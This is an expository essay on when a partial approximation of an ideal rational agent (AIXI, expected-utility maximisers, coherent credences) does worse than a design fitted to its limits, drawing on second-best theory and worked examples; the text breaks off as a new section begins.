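# When a Partial Approximation of an Ideal Agent Is Worse Than a Different Design

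## Ideal agents and the limited systems meant to resemble them

An ideal agent is a model of an agent that satisfies every condition of some standard of rationality, usually with unlimited computation. Economists use such models to prove theorems about markets, philosophers use them to work out what people ought to believe, and computer scientists use them as specifications for machines. Real agents, whether people or programs, are limited. They have finite time, memory and knowledge, and so they make errors. (Much of the literature says "bounded" for "limited".)

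If an agent cannot be ideal, the natural view is that its designer should make it as nearly ideal as possible. The philosopher Marc-Kevin Daoust (2024), in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, calls this view, that closer to the ideal is better, the Approximation Thesis. *Resource Bounded Agents*, an entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives two arguments for it. The first is an analogy with physics, where introductory models leave out friction and later ones add it. The second is that rationality seems to come in degrees. An adult who checks many beliefs for contradictions seems more rational than a child who checks few, even though no human could check them all. Checking 140 logically independent beliefs would mean going through about 1.4 × 10^42 combinations of true and false, which would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years. (The entry calls these combinations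 "pairs" of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs; the larger number is 2^140, the number of rows in a truth table.)

The physics analogy is weaker than it looks because physicists give up the frictionless model once they have a better one, whereas philosophers often treat their ideal agent as the final standard. The argument from degrees assumes that each step towards the ideal is an improvement, which is the point in dispute. An agent with most of the ideal's parts may do worse than one designed for its limits from the start.

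### The ideal, piece by piece

The standard ideal in economics and AI is the expected-utility maximiser. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In the notation of Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, an action x leads to an observation y with probability Q(y | x), and the agent takes the action with the highest value of

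EU(x) = Σ_y Q(y | x) · U(x, y)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance of rain. They value a dry walk without an umbrella at 10, a soaking at 0, and any walk with an umbrella at 8. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 7 and taking it has an expected utility of 8, so they take it.

Bayesian updating revises such probabilities when evidence comes in. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the prior chance of rain is 30%, and the sky is clear at breakfast on 20% of rainy days and 80% of dry ones. After a clear breakfast sky, the weights are 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for rain and 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 for no rain. The chance of rain drops to 0.06/0.62, a little under 10%, so the agent leaves the umbrella at home.

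None of this explains where the original 30% came from. The Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, is an attempt at a universal starting point. It covers every program that could have produced the data so far, and gives a program of length |p| bits the weight 2^(−|p|), so simpler programs get more weight. Ten extra bits cost a program a factor of about a thousand. The probability of a string x is then the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

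M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over programs p whose output starts with x

This predictor is very good. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) reports that if a predictor that already knows the true (computable) source of the data makes E errors, Solomonoff's makes at most E + O(√E).

Hutter (2000) introduced AIXI in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* as an agent that combines decision theory with Solomonoff's theory of prediction. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. AIXI assigns a weight to every computable environment, giving more to simpler ones, and updates these weights by Bayes' rule. To choose an action, it looks ahead through every possible future, taking the maximum over its own actions and the average over the environment's responses. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain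 in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward when averaged over all computable environments using the initial weights, though AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment.

Nobody can implement any of these ideals exactly. Maximizing expected utility takes too much computation. Ortega and colleagues describe the perfectly rational chooser as a procedure that evaluates every option on a list and returns the best, but in realistic problems the list is so long that an agent can inspect only a negligible part of it. No program can compute the Solomonoff prior or AIXI, however long it runs.

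Leike and Hutter give a short proof that no program can be AIXI. Suppose some program were. Then one could write an environment that contains a copy of that program and gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent acts as the copy does, and 1 at every step once the agent departs from it. This environment is itself a program, so AIXI's prior gives it some positive weight w. AIXI always acts as its copy does, so it receives only zeros and learns to expect more of them, and the value it expects from carrying on eventually falls below w. But the environment's predictions have all been correct, so its weight has not dropped, and in that environment departing would earn 1 at every step from then on. AIXI therefore values departing at w or more. Since AIXI chooses the action it values most, it must depart, which contradicts the fact that it always acts as its copy does.

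Researchers therefore approximate AIXI. Hutter's own version limits computation time to t and program length to l, and it outperforms every other agent within those limits. But running it takes time on the order of t · 2^l, so at l = 100 bits it needs about 10^30 times as much computation time as the agents it outperforms are allowed. A more practical approach is to replace parts of AIXI with ones that need less computation. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes an agent called MC-AIXI-CTW, which replaces Solomonoff's prior with an efficient prediction algorithm and the full lookahead with a search that samples possible futures. Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, similarly describe the pretraining of large AI models on internet text as a resource-bounded approximation of universal compression. They leave open how closely today's AI agents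 match the rest of AIXI's design, and they acknowledge that practical, scalable algorithms derived from the theory remain elusive.

### The right answer, however late

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian distinguished several things people mean by a rational machine. We can apply these distinctions to an example from a short essay on the website Edge, in which a bystander sees a car heading toward a pedestrian.

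A perfectly rational agent acts at every instant to maximise expected utility, given what it has observed. The perfectly rational bystander makes the best possible move the moment the car appears. No physical agent can do this outside trivial settings, because choosing takes computation, which takes time.

A calculatively rational agent eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it began deliberating. For example, a calculatively rational bystander trying to pull someone out of the path of a car would work out the ideal angle and force, but only after the car had passed. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess program that finds the right move but may take 10^50 times too long.

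A program is boundedly optimal if it is the best one that a given machine can run in a given environment. The boundedly optimal bystander uses whichever decision procedure, of all those their brain could run, does best on average across the emergencies they are likely to meet. That procedure might be as crude as "grab the nearest arm and step back", even though this will sometimes be the wrong move.

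In symbols, if V is the value that an agent achieves over a set of environments **E**, then the perfectly rational agent and the bounded-optimal program are

f_opt = argmax V(f, **E**), over all functions f from observations to actions

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over the programs l that machine M can run

Limited agents are judged by the same measure of success as ideal ones, but only feasible behaviours are candidates. Russell and Subramanian call a behaviour feasible if some program on the machine produces it on time, and feasible behaviours are a much smaller set than computable ones. They object to a compromise they call metalevel rationality, which keeps the ideal and also optimises deliberation, so that the agent thinks for exactly as long as thinking is useful. Their objection is that working out how long to think is itself a computation, often a harder one than the original problem.

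Under bounded optimality, a best program always exists because a finite machine can hold only finitely many programs, but the definition does not show how to find it. Russell and Subramanian concede that they cannot name the best chess program for a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory. They also believe, though they say it is unproven, that designs meeting the calculative standard may be poor starting points for the search. If they are wrong, building the ideal agent and then speeding it up is a sound research strategy.

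The search for a standard that fits the agent began before AI researchers took it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes the economist Herbert Simon, who in 1955 wanted to replace "the global rationality of economic man" with behaviour that suits the information and computing power organisms actually have. Simon proposed satisficing, or taking the first option that is good enough, which is a very different design from searching for the best one. If one option in a hundred is acceptable, an agent that draws options at random will need about a hundred draws, whether the list holds ten thousand or a million. Ortega and colleagues build on this idea and find in a simulation with a million options that performance depends on the effort spent and on how common good options are, but not on the length of the list. The usual objection to satisficing is that deciding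 what counts as good enough may be as hard as finding the best option. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies similar thinking to AI agents, and proposes to judge an agent's decisions relative to the information, time and resources it had when it made them.

One can accept all this and still use the ideal for a different purpose. In *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, the philosopher David Thorstad distinguishes between two uses of an ideal. It can describe a perfect state that agents should approach as closely as they reasonably can, or it can be a standard for judging whatever a limited agent does. Bounded optimality uses expected utility only as a standard. Thorstad also points out that there can be reason to depart from the perfect state even when thinking takes no time or effort, since simple rules sometimes beat complex ones because the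 complex ones fit accidents in the data.

### Four ways to be close to an ideal

"As nearly ideal as possible" also has several meanings, of which Daoust lists four. An agent can be close to the ideal in its settings, in the value it achieves, in how many of the ideal's features it has, or in the relationships among its variables.

Daoust gives the example of a party. In the ideal case, a hundred guests come and there is cake for a hundred, but in fact nobody comes. Baking for a hundred would preserve a feature of the ideal case but would be silly. Preserving the relationship of one slice per guest gives the sensible answer, which is to bake no cake. But preserving a relationship can also give the wrong answer. Suppose the ideal party also includes dinner, but in fact ten guests come and the caterer doesn't, so everyone is hungry enough for two slices.

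| Sense of approximation | What it asks for | Slices to serve |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Settings as near as possible to the ideal ones | 100 |
| Features | As many features of the ideal as possible | 100 |
| Relationships | As many of the ideal's ratios as possible | 10 |
| Value | As much of the ideal's value as possible | 20 |

Dinner and cake are partial substitutes here, so the right amount of one depends on the other. The goal is therefore not separable, meaning that its parts do not contribute to it independently. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved in 1956 that, under conditions like these, keeping the ideal's remaining relationships can be a mistake once one of them has failed.

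Moving closer to an ideal can reduce value even when there is only one variable. Daoust draws a curve with a modest peak, then a dip, then the highest peak, which is the ideal. Someone between the modest peak and the bottom of the dip loses value with each step towards the ideal until they pass the lowest point. If they cannot get past it, they do best to move away from the ideal, back towards the modest peak.

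The calculatively rational bystander is a case of the same conflict. Their reasoning shares nearly every feature of the ideal agent's, but the pedestrian still dies. If the Approximation Thesis is about value, it is close to trivial, since more value is better by definition. It is more interesting in the other three senses. These are also the senses a designer can act on, because a designer can copy the ideal's parts and ratios directly but cannot copy its results.

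### What limits do to a guarantee

A guarantee here is a proved statement that an agent meeting certain assumptions will behave or perform in a specified way. If the agent does not fully meet those assumptions, the guarantee may weaken in proportion to the error, fail entirely, or hold only after a redesign. For each case below, the main questions are which of these happens and whether a different design does better.

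People usually hope that an agent's performance will worsen only in proportion to its errors, and sometimes it does. Suppose an agent estimates the value of every option to within an error e and takes the option with the highest estimate. At worst, it underestimates the best option by e and overestimates the chosen one by e, so it loses at most 2e. Halving e halves the worst possible loss. One of Russell and Subramanian's results on learning has a bound of this form. The argument holds only if every estimate is within e of the true value, including the estimates for options the agent has hardly ever tried.

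A result about ideal agents can be false for limited ones, rather than approximately true. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When unlimited players meet for a known number of rounds, the only equilibrium is defection throughout. Both defect in the last round because there is no later play to influence. Since the last round is then settled, both also defect in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem of Abraham Neyman about players that are finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. If that number is less than exponential in the number of rounds, an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists, so these limited players can do better than unlimited ones.

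AIXI's optimality can also fail. It depends on the true environment being one that AIXI considers, and AIXI considers only environments that, roughly speaking, a program could generate. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that because AIXI itself is not a program, a world containing a second AIXI falls outside the class that the first can represent. More computing power would not help, because the true environment would still be missing from the set of hypotheses. The remedy is a wider framework that includes other universal agents.

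Leike and Hutter give an example of a guarantee that requires a redesign. They find that AIXI with an infinite horizon has no anytime algorithm, meaning a program that one can stop at any moment for a provisional answer and whose answers eventually settle on the right one. One obstacle is that it is very hard to establish that two actions have exactly the same value. Letting the agent settle for any action within a small ε of the best helps with such ties, but it is not enough. The original definition of value counts only rewards in futures that go on forever, so an agent choosing between a reward of 1 followed by the end of the world and a reward of ε followed by an endless future with no reward takes the ε. Leike and Hutter redefine value so that every reward counts, and with both changes an anytime algorithm exists, although nobody running it can tell how close its current answer is to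 the right one.

A redesign can also deliberately change how the agent acts. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) proves a guarantee for a user, Alice, who consults AI models, on the strong assumption that a perfectly aligned model could teach Alice exactly which action is best. To relax this assumption so that approximate knowledge is enough, the paper has Alice report beliefs honestly and choose actions at random, favouring those that look better, whereas an ideal agent would always choose the one that looks best. One can read this rule as a model of human weakness. The paper also offers a reading in which a fully strategic Alice commits to the rule deliberately because its guarantee is more robust.

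## The theorem of the second best

Suppose a single firm makes all the paint in a town, and its factory pollutes the river. The firm holds back output to keep the price high, which tends to give people too little paint. It also ignores the damage to the river, which tends to make it produce too much. Suppose buyers will take Q tins at a price of 10 − Q, and each tin costs 2 to make and does 4 worth of damage. The monopolist's profit is highest at 4 tins. That is also the best output for the town, since the fourth tin is worth 6 to its buyer and costs 6 once the river is included. If the government breaks up the monopoly but leaves the pollution alone, competition pushes the price down to 2 and output up to 8, and the town's net benefit falls from 8 to 0. The break-up would have helped if each tin did less than 2 worth of damage, so the decision depends on the pollution as well as the monopoly.

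In what economists call a second-best problem, one condition of the optimum cannot be met, and meeting the others may then no longer be best. The problem matters in economics because of a theorem that perfectly competitive markets, under strict assumptions, allocate goods efficiently, meaning that nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Real markets rarely if ever satisfy these assumptions. The political philosopher David Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, describes the tempting response, which was to get as close to perfect competition as possible.

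Lipsey and Lancaster's 1956 theorem undermined that reply. In *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, Lipsey (2007) recalls reading an article on customs unions and realising that many economists were discovering the same result in different contexts. Lancaster had come to a similar idea from a book by Paul Samuelson, and wrote the main proof that afternoon. Lipsey did not know then that Samuelson and Vilfredo Pareto had already made the point.

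### Why the remaining conditions change

The proof starts with a function F(x₁, …, xₙ) to maximise. In the economic version, F is social welfare and the x's are quantities of goods. A constraint G(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 limits which combinations are possible, because making more of one good leaves less labour and material for the rest. Write Fᵢ for the rate at which F rises as xᵢ rises, and Gᵢ for the corresponding rate for G. Lagrange's method, the standard technique for such problems, sets the derivatives of F − λG to zero, where λ is the price of using up a little more of the constraint. This gives Fᵢ = λGᵢ for every good. Dividing by the equation for good n removes λ:

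Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ, for i = 1, …, n − 1

The left side is the amount of good n that people would accept in exchange for a little of good i. The right side is the amount of good n that the economy must give up to produce that little of good i. At the optimum, the two sides are equal for every pair of goods, and these equalities are the "conditions" in the theorem.

An example in Wiens (2015), in *Assessing Ideal Theories*, has a coconut monopoly. A coconut and a pound of apples both sell for $3. The apples cost $3 to produce but the coconut only $1.50. Shoppers therefore treat one coconut as worth one pound of apples, although the economy could make two coconuts with the resources that go into that pound. Everyone could gain if producers grew fewer apples and more coconuts. (Wiens's text has the shift going the other way, which his own prices rule out.)

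Now suppose the monopoly is there to stay. Lipsey and Lancaster represent this with a second constraint, which keeps one of the conditions wrong by a factor k:

F₁/Fₙ = k · G₁/Gₙ, with k ≠ 1

If coconuts are good 1 and apples are good n, k is 2. The planner now maximises F subject to both constraints, so the function to differentiate is

F − βG − μ(F₁/Fₙ − k · G₁/Gₙ)

Here β and μ are the prices of the two constraints, and μ is zero only if the new constraint costs nothing. Let Hᵢ be the rate at which the expression in brackets changes with xᵢ. The new conditions are Fᵢ = βGᵢ + μHᵢ, or, after dividing as before,

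Fᵢ/Fₙ = (βGᵢ + μHᵢ) / (βGₙ + μHₙ)

This matches the old condition only if Hᵢ/Gᵢ happens to equal Hₙ/Gₙ. In the ideal economy, a planner deciding how many bananas to grow weighs their value against their cost. With the coconut monopoly in place, the planner must also consider that eating more bananas may change how much people want coconuts and apples. The term μHᵢ accounts for this side effect, which changes the best quantity of bananas even though nothing has gone wrong in the banana market.

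Daoust works through a small case in which welfare from three goods is ab + bc + ca and a resource constraint limits how much of each is available. The highest possible welfare is about 1.218. If the ratio in one of the two optimality conditions is stuck at twice its ideal value, the highest welfare still attainable is about 1.108, and attaining it requires breaking the other condition too. Keeping the other condition gives about 1.097, so following the ideal's remaining rule loses only about 1% of the attainable welfare. The theorem does not determine the size of this loss, which can be tiny or very large.

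### One variable stuck

An even simpler case has two variables and no resource constraint. Let

V = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)² − 1.5(x − 1)(y − 1)

V is greatest at x = 1, y = 1, where it is 0. The last term makes x and y partial substitutes, so a shortage of one makes more of the other useful. If x is stuck at 0, then V = −1 − (y − 1)² + 1.5(y − 1). Keeping y at its ideal setting of 1 gives V = −1. Setting the derivative to zero, −2(y − 1) + 1.5 = 0, shows that V is greatest at y = 1.75. There V is about −0.44, so changing y avoids more than half of the loss.

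If we delete the interaction term, V becomes −1 − (y − 1)² when x is stuck at 0, and y = 1 is best again. If we keep the term but reverse its sign, so that x and y work better together, the best y is 0.25, because y is of little use without x. The table gives V for each version with x stuck at 0.

| Interaction term | y = 0.25 | y = 1 | y = 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5(x − 1)(y − 1): substitutes | −2.69 | −1 | −0.44 |
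| None: separable | −1.56 | −1 | −1.56 |
| +1.5(x − 1)(y − 1): complements | −0.44 | −1 | −2.69 |

In this example a variable is stuck at the wrong level, whereas the constraint in Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem holds a ratio at the wrong value. Wiens shows that this difference matters because the marginal conditions for the other variables still hold when only a level is stuck. In the example, the ideal and y = 1.75 both satisfy the rule "raise y until a little more of it adds nothing", so the rule is still right even though the ideal's value of y is now wrong. When a ratio is stuck, the rule itself has to change.

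Wiens concludes that a stuck level gives no reason to worry about surprising departures from the ideal. His illustration is a weak test of this. In it, a society's value is the product of its freedom, equality and security, and equality is capped at 0.6 when the ideal is about 0.76. Only the product of equality and security matters in his formulas, so raising security fully makes up for the lost equality, and the cap doesn't reduce the society's value. The general point still follows from the derivation, but it is of little help to a designer who copies the ideal's settings, because keeping y at 1 gives a bad result even if the correct adjustment is unsurprising.

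### When piecemeal improvement is safe

If F and G are both separable in the strict sense, meaning that each is a sum of parts that each depend on only one variable, then Hᵢ is zero for every good outside the stuck pair, and the first-best conditions among those goods still hold. A reformer can then improve one part of the economy without considering the others. The economists Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston made this argument in 1965. Lipsey accepts it in principle, but says he knows of few if any empirical demonstrations that part of an economy is separable. He and Lancaster had meant to exclude such cases by assuming a general equilibrium, in which everything depends on everything else.

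A weaker hope is that interactions exist but are few. Arnold Harberger argued in 1971 that a reformer need consider only activities that are already distorted and noticeably affected by the reform, and that there are not many of these. Lipsey replies that close to 100% of activities are distorted, counting firms that set their own prices, poor information and missing markets as well as taxes. He also knows of no evidence that a typical policy affects only a few activities. Harberger's claim is empirical, and Lipsey argues that economists have to check it case by case.

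When there are interactions, their direction determines the right policy. Lipsey gives the example of a small country that makes good X, imports Y and Z, and cannot change its tariff on Z. The tariff makes people buy too little Z and too much X. If people tend to use Y together with X, the best tariff on Y is higher than the one on Z, because taxing Y discourages them from buying X. If Y is a substitute for both, the best tariff on Y is between zero and the tariff on Z. If people use Y with Z, the country should subsidise Y. Free trade in Y, which the ideal prescribes, is not the best policy in any of the three cases.

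Lipsey uses this example against several general rules for piecemeal reform. One is that cutting the highest tariff always helps, which fails if people use that good together with X and its tariff is only slightly above the other one. He also rejects the rule that two small distortions are better than one large one. He says in a footnote that a 50% tariff on both imports is worse than a 100% tariff on one and none on the other, but his own formula gives the opposite result. Under the formula, the single tariff is better only when the uniform rate is above about 800%, so the rule has exceptions, but this one matters little for policy.

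Shrinking every distortion in the same proportion is a much safer rule. Suppose that x can now move in the example above, and that we start from x = 0 and y = 1.75. Moving both variables halfway to the ideal gives x = 0.5 and y = 1.375, and raises V from −0.44 to −0.11. This works despite the interaction because V is concave. Its graph is a single dome, so a straight path towards the top never goes down. In 1970, Edward Foster and Hugo Sonnenschein published an early result on proportional reductions in price distortions, and other economists followed. Lipsey examines six rules and finds that only this one needs no restrictive assumption about which goods are substitutes.

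He objects that nobody knows how to measure an equal reduction in things as different as a tax, a monopoly and a lack of information. The rule also requires every distortion to be movable, but in a second-best problem at least one is not. If x remains at 0 and only y moves halfway from 1.75 toward 1, V falls from −0.44 to −0.58.

There is also an argument for keeping the ideal's settings when one knows that interactions exist but not which way they go. Lipsey attributes it to the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who published it in 1977. If substitutes and complements are equally likely in the table, setting y to 1.75 or to 0.25 gives an average of −1.56, while y = 1 gives −1 for certain. The average is lower because a correction in the wrong direction loses more than one in the right direction gains.

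Lipsey objects that Ng's argument assumes that damage accelerates with distance from the ideal, which need not be true. In his model, no finite tariff can reduce welfare to zero, so beyond some point each further increase does less harm than the last. Ng's argument also stops working once the designer has good evidence about the direction. In the example, knowing for certain whether x and y are substitutes or complements is worth 0.56, the difference between −1 and −0.44.

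Lipsey thinks piecemeal improvement is still possible, but that it relies on knowledge of the particular case. He mentions Ontario Hydro, an electricity company that for years charged the average cost of its power. The company kept building new plants whenever demand exceeded supply at that price, even though they cost more than the average to run and customers would not have paid what the extra power cost. An economist can find that mistake without a model of the whole Canadian economy. Lipsey thinks such work needs evidence and judgement as well as theory, and he treats the theorem as a warning to look for side effects elsewhere.

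### The "fallacy of approximation"

The theorem applies to maximisation in general, not only to markets, as Lipsey and Lancaster noted. Wiens applies it to political ideals and suggests that it could also be used to study rational belief. Political philosophers had already been using it to warn against approximating ideals. In Robert Goodin's best-known example, a buyer's ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce. If none is for sale, the buyer may well prefer a year-old black Mercedes to a new silver Ford, even though the Ford has two of the ideal car's three features.

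David Estlund uses the term "fallacy of approximation" for the mistake of assuming that if a set of conditions is valuable as a whole, having more of them is always better than having fewer. *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*, by Hammerton and Patra, gives an example adapted from Estlund. A doctor prescribes Pill A for a critical heart condition and Pill B for the debilitating side effects of Pill A. Taking both is best, but if one is out of stock, taking the other alone may be a bad idea, even though one pill is closer to the prescription than none. By contrast, a patient who needs treatment for a sprained ankle and dry eyes but can get only the eye drops should use them, because the two treatments work independently.

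Hammerton and Patra agree that such reasoning can fail but argue that philosophers have misread the theorem. Goodin reads Lipsey and Lancaster as showing that the second-best state is necessarily unlike the ideal in every respect. According to Hammerton and Patra, Lipsey and Lancaster proved only that it need not be like the ideal. The misreading comes from Lipsey and Lancaster's own statement that the second-best optimum is "achieved only by departing from all other optimum conditions". Wiens points out that economists have long known that this claim is too strong.

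"Not necessarily" is the correct reading if one knows nothing about F and G. But when the variables interact, the remaining conditions usually fail. They still hold under a stuck ratio only if Hᵢ/Gᵢ and Hₙ/Gₙ are equal, and there is usually no reason for them to be.

Hammerton and Patra also complain that people cite the theorem where its assumptions fail. The theorem requires functions that are non-separable and differentiable, which roughly means that their graphs have no breaks or sharp corners. But the colour of a car and the choice of whether to take a pill are not quantities that one can vary smoothly. These examples may show that approximation can fail, but Lipsey and Lancaster's proof does not cover them.

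Approximation can also fail when no variables interact. In another of Hammerton and Patra's examples, a financial adviser recommends paying an extra $1,000 into a retirement fund because the government will match it, but the saver has only $900. If the government matches every dollar up to $1,000, paying in $900 is the best available choice. If it pays $1,000 only to people who contribute at least $1,000, the saver gets no match, and the adviser had recommended contributing only if there was one. The example has a single variable, and the saver gets within 10% of the ideal. The approximation fails because of the threshold, and separability does not prevent that.

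The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, looks for conditions under which closeness to the ideal is a safe guide. He finds it plausible that the closest achievable state is the best one if we describe states only by things that are good in themselves, these contribute separately, and more of each is always better. This depends on how we measure closeness. Suppose the ideal has 10 units of each of two goods, and a unit of the first is worth ten times as much as a unit of the second. A state with 9 units of the first and none of the second is worth 90 units of the second good. A state with 5 of the first and 9 of the second is worth only 59, although it is closer to the ideal in straight-line distance. The claim is safe if the measure of closeness gives each good its proper weight, but anyone who knows the weights can compare the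 values directly.

Wiens narrows the theorem differently, by asking which conditions must fail before it applies. John Rawls's theory of justice assumes that society is closed to the outside world and that citizens have a sense of justice. From these and other assumptions he derives principles, including equal basic liberties and the difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. Goodin treats the theorem as relevant whenever a background assumption is false. Wiens replies that Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem concerns the conditions derived from such assumptions, not the assumptions themselves. It applies if, for example, society fails to secure equal liberties. Whether society should still follow the difference principle is then an open question.

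The same distinction applies to ideal agents. Unlimited computation is a background assumption, while "take the action with the highest expected utility" is something the agent is supposed to do. The theorem applies only if the agent fails to satisfy one of the conditions that characterise the optimum and its goal makes those conditions interact, so a machine's slowness alone is not enough.

Wiens still thinks the theorem is a serious challenge to anyone who recommends approximating an unattainable ideal. To justify the recommendation, they would have to compare the likely result of approximating the ideal with those of the feasible alternatives. But that comparison would already tell them which option is best, and resemblance to the ideal would give them no further reason to choose it.

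Hammerton and Patra reply, in effect, that people reason by approximation when they cannot make the comparison. They treat such reasoning as a rule of thumb that is as strong as the correlation between resemblance and value. Ranking plain gold pieces from one foundry by weight puts their market values in the right order. For gold jewellery, the ranking will usually be right, though good craftsmanship can outweigh a few grams. If the pieces include an 1837 sovereign and a bangle that belonged to Princess Diana, weight is almost useless for predicting price. Similarly, suppose a patient has lost the instructions for two unfamiliar pills. If the pills are for unrelated minor complaints, taking one is probably better than taking neither, but if one might control the side effects of the other, the patient should call the doctor first.

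## Degrees of belief: should a limited reasoner aim at coherence?

A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Many philosophers hold that an ideal reasoner's credences are coherent, which here means that they obey the axioms of probability. For example, the reasoner's credences that a coin will land heads and that it will land tails must add up to 1, and its credence in every logical truth must be 1.

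One argument for this ideal is about betting. Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* discusses someone whose credence is 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails. If credences are fair prices for bets, this person will sell a bet that pays $1 on heads and another that pays $1 on tails for 20 cents each. A bookmaker who buys both pays 40 cents and collects $1 however the coin lands, so the seller is certain to lose 60 cents. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Bruno de Finetti introduced the word "incoherent" for credences that are open to a Dutch book, and these are exactly the credences that break the axioms.

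The other main argument is about accuracy. The Brier score penalises each credence by the square of its distance from the truth, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Credences of 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails incur a penalty of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 however the coin lands, while credences of 0.5 and 0.5 incur only 0.5. James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any incoherent credences, there are coherent ones that are more accurate whatever the truth is.

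No limited reasoner is fully coherent. Jackson points out in *Settling the Unsettled* that most people would sensibly give an unproven theorem a credence of about 0.5, although coherence requires 1 if it is a logical truth. Checking a large set of credences for coherence is also at least as hard as checking beliefs for contradictions, and checking even 140 beliefs takes impossibly long.

### Measuring the distance to coherence

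Even if a reasoner can't reach coherence, getting closer to it may still be worthwhile. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, describe how they have defended this view. They identify something valuable about coherent credences, then look for a measure of distance from coherence on which getting closer brings more of that value.

Jackson lists four measures of distance to coherence that Julia Staffel considers. For credences of 0.2 and 0.2, the absolute distance, which is the sum of the changes needed, is 0.6. The Euclidean (straight-line) distance is about 0.42, and the Chebyshev distance, which is the largest single change, is 0.3. The fourth measure, KL divergence, uses the ratios of the probabilities and depends on which pair comes first. From the nearest coherent pair to the incoherent one, it is about 0.92.

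De Bona and Staffel report that the absolute distance equals the largest sure loss a bookmaker can inflict when no single bet has a stake above $1. In the example, that loss is 60 cents. Moving in a straight line towards any coherent credences therefore reduces the sure loss, and going halfway at least halves it.

Any straight path to coherence reduces the sure loss, but De Bona and Staffel's guarantee of greater accuracy covers only the straight line to the nearest coherent credences, with distance measured in a way that matches the accuracy score. The score must be continuous, add up over statements, and be strictly proper, meaning that a coherent agent always expects its own credences to score best. It must also be convex, so that the penalty for a mixture of two sets of credences is never worse than the same mixture of their penalties. Under these conditions, every step along the line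 improves accuracy whatever the truth is, as well as reducing the sure loss. Staffel (2018), in *Unsettled Thoughts*, builds on such results to argue that less irrational credences are generally more accurate and better guides to action.

One can plot a reasoner's credences in a claim and its negation as a point on a graph. The coherent points form the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the Brier penalty is the squared distance to the end that matches the truth. Moving from an incoherent point straight to the nearest point on the line brings the credences closer to both ends, so it lowers the penalty whether or not the claim is true.

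Now suppose the bettor knows the coin has a 20% chance of landing heads. The table compares moving the bettor's credences towards the nearest coherent ones with moving them towards the known chances.

| Credence in heads, tails | Sure loss | Penalty if heads | Penalty if tails | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2 | $0.60 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.35, 0.35 | $0.30 | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0.545 |
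| 0.5, 0.5 | $0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2, 0.5 | $0.30 | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | $0 | 1.28 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

(Konek's own table gives different penalties for the two halfway points, but his expected penalties agree with these.)

Both paths reduce the sure loss equally, but the path to the chances is better on average, even though it increases the penalty if the coin lands heads. The other path can also lead to worse decisions. Konek considers a choice between a safe bet that pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and a risky one that loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. The risky bet is worth 4.6 on average and the safe one 3.8. Someone who relies on their credence in heads will choose the risky bet if that credence is below 1/3. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 removes the sure loss but makes them choose the worse bet.

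Konek concludes that sure loss is a poor measure of how well credences guide action. He instead measures how far the agent's choices fall short of the best available ones, averaged over all the yes-or-no decisions it might face. This measure is also strictly proper. For credences in a statement and its negation, he shows that some step towards coherence improves both accuracy and guidance, provided that the two scores are similar enough. Standard scores can fail this condition. If the spherical score measures accuracy and the logarithmic score measures guidance, no step from credences of 0.9 and 0.2 is guaranteed to improve both. Konek does not fully defend the similarity condition.

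The coin example is a weaker objection to approximating the whole Bayesian ideal, which also requires matching one's credences to known chances. Only credences of 0.2 and 0.8 are coherent and match the chances. The mistake was to approach one part of the ideal by giving up another. Jackson describes a strategy in Staffel's book that avoids this by measuring the distance to the nearest credences that meet all the requirements together. Staffel also presents her theory as a way to evaluate reasoners, not as a guide to changing their minds, which she says it cannot provide.

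### Ideal rules for reasoners who have already gone wrong

Reasoners also have to form new credences from existing ones. Staffel (2017), in *Should I Pretend I'm Perfect?*, shows that the rules an ideal agent would use to do this do not always give non-ideal agents the best results.

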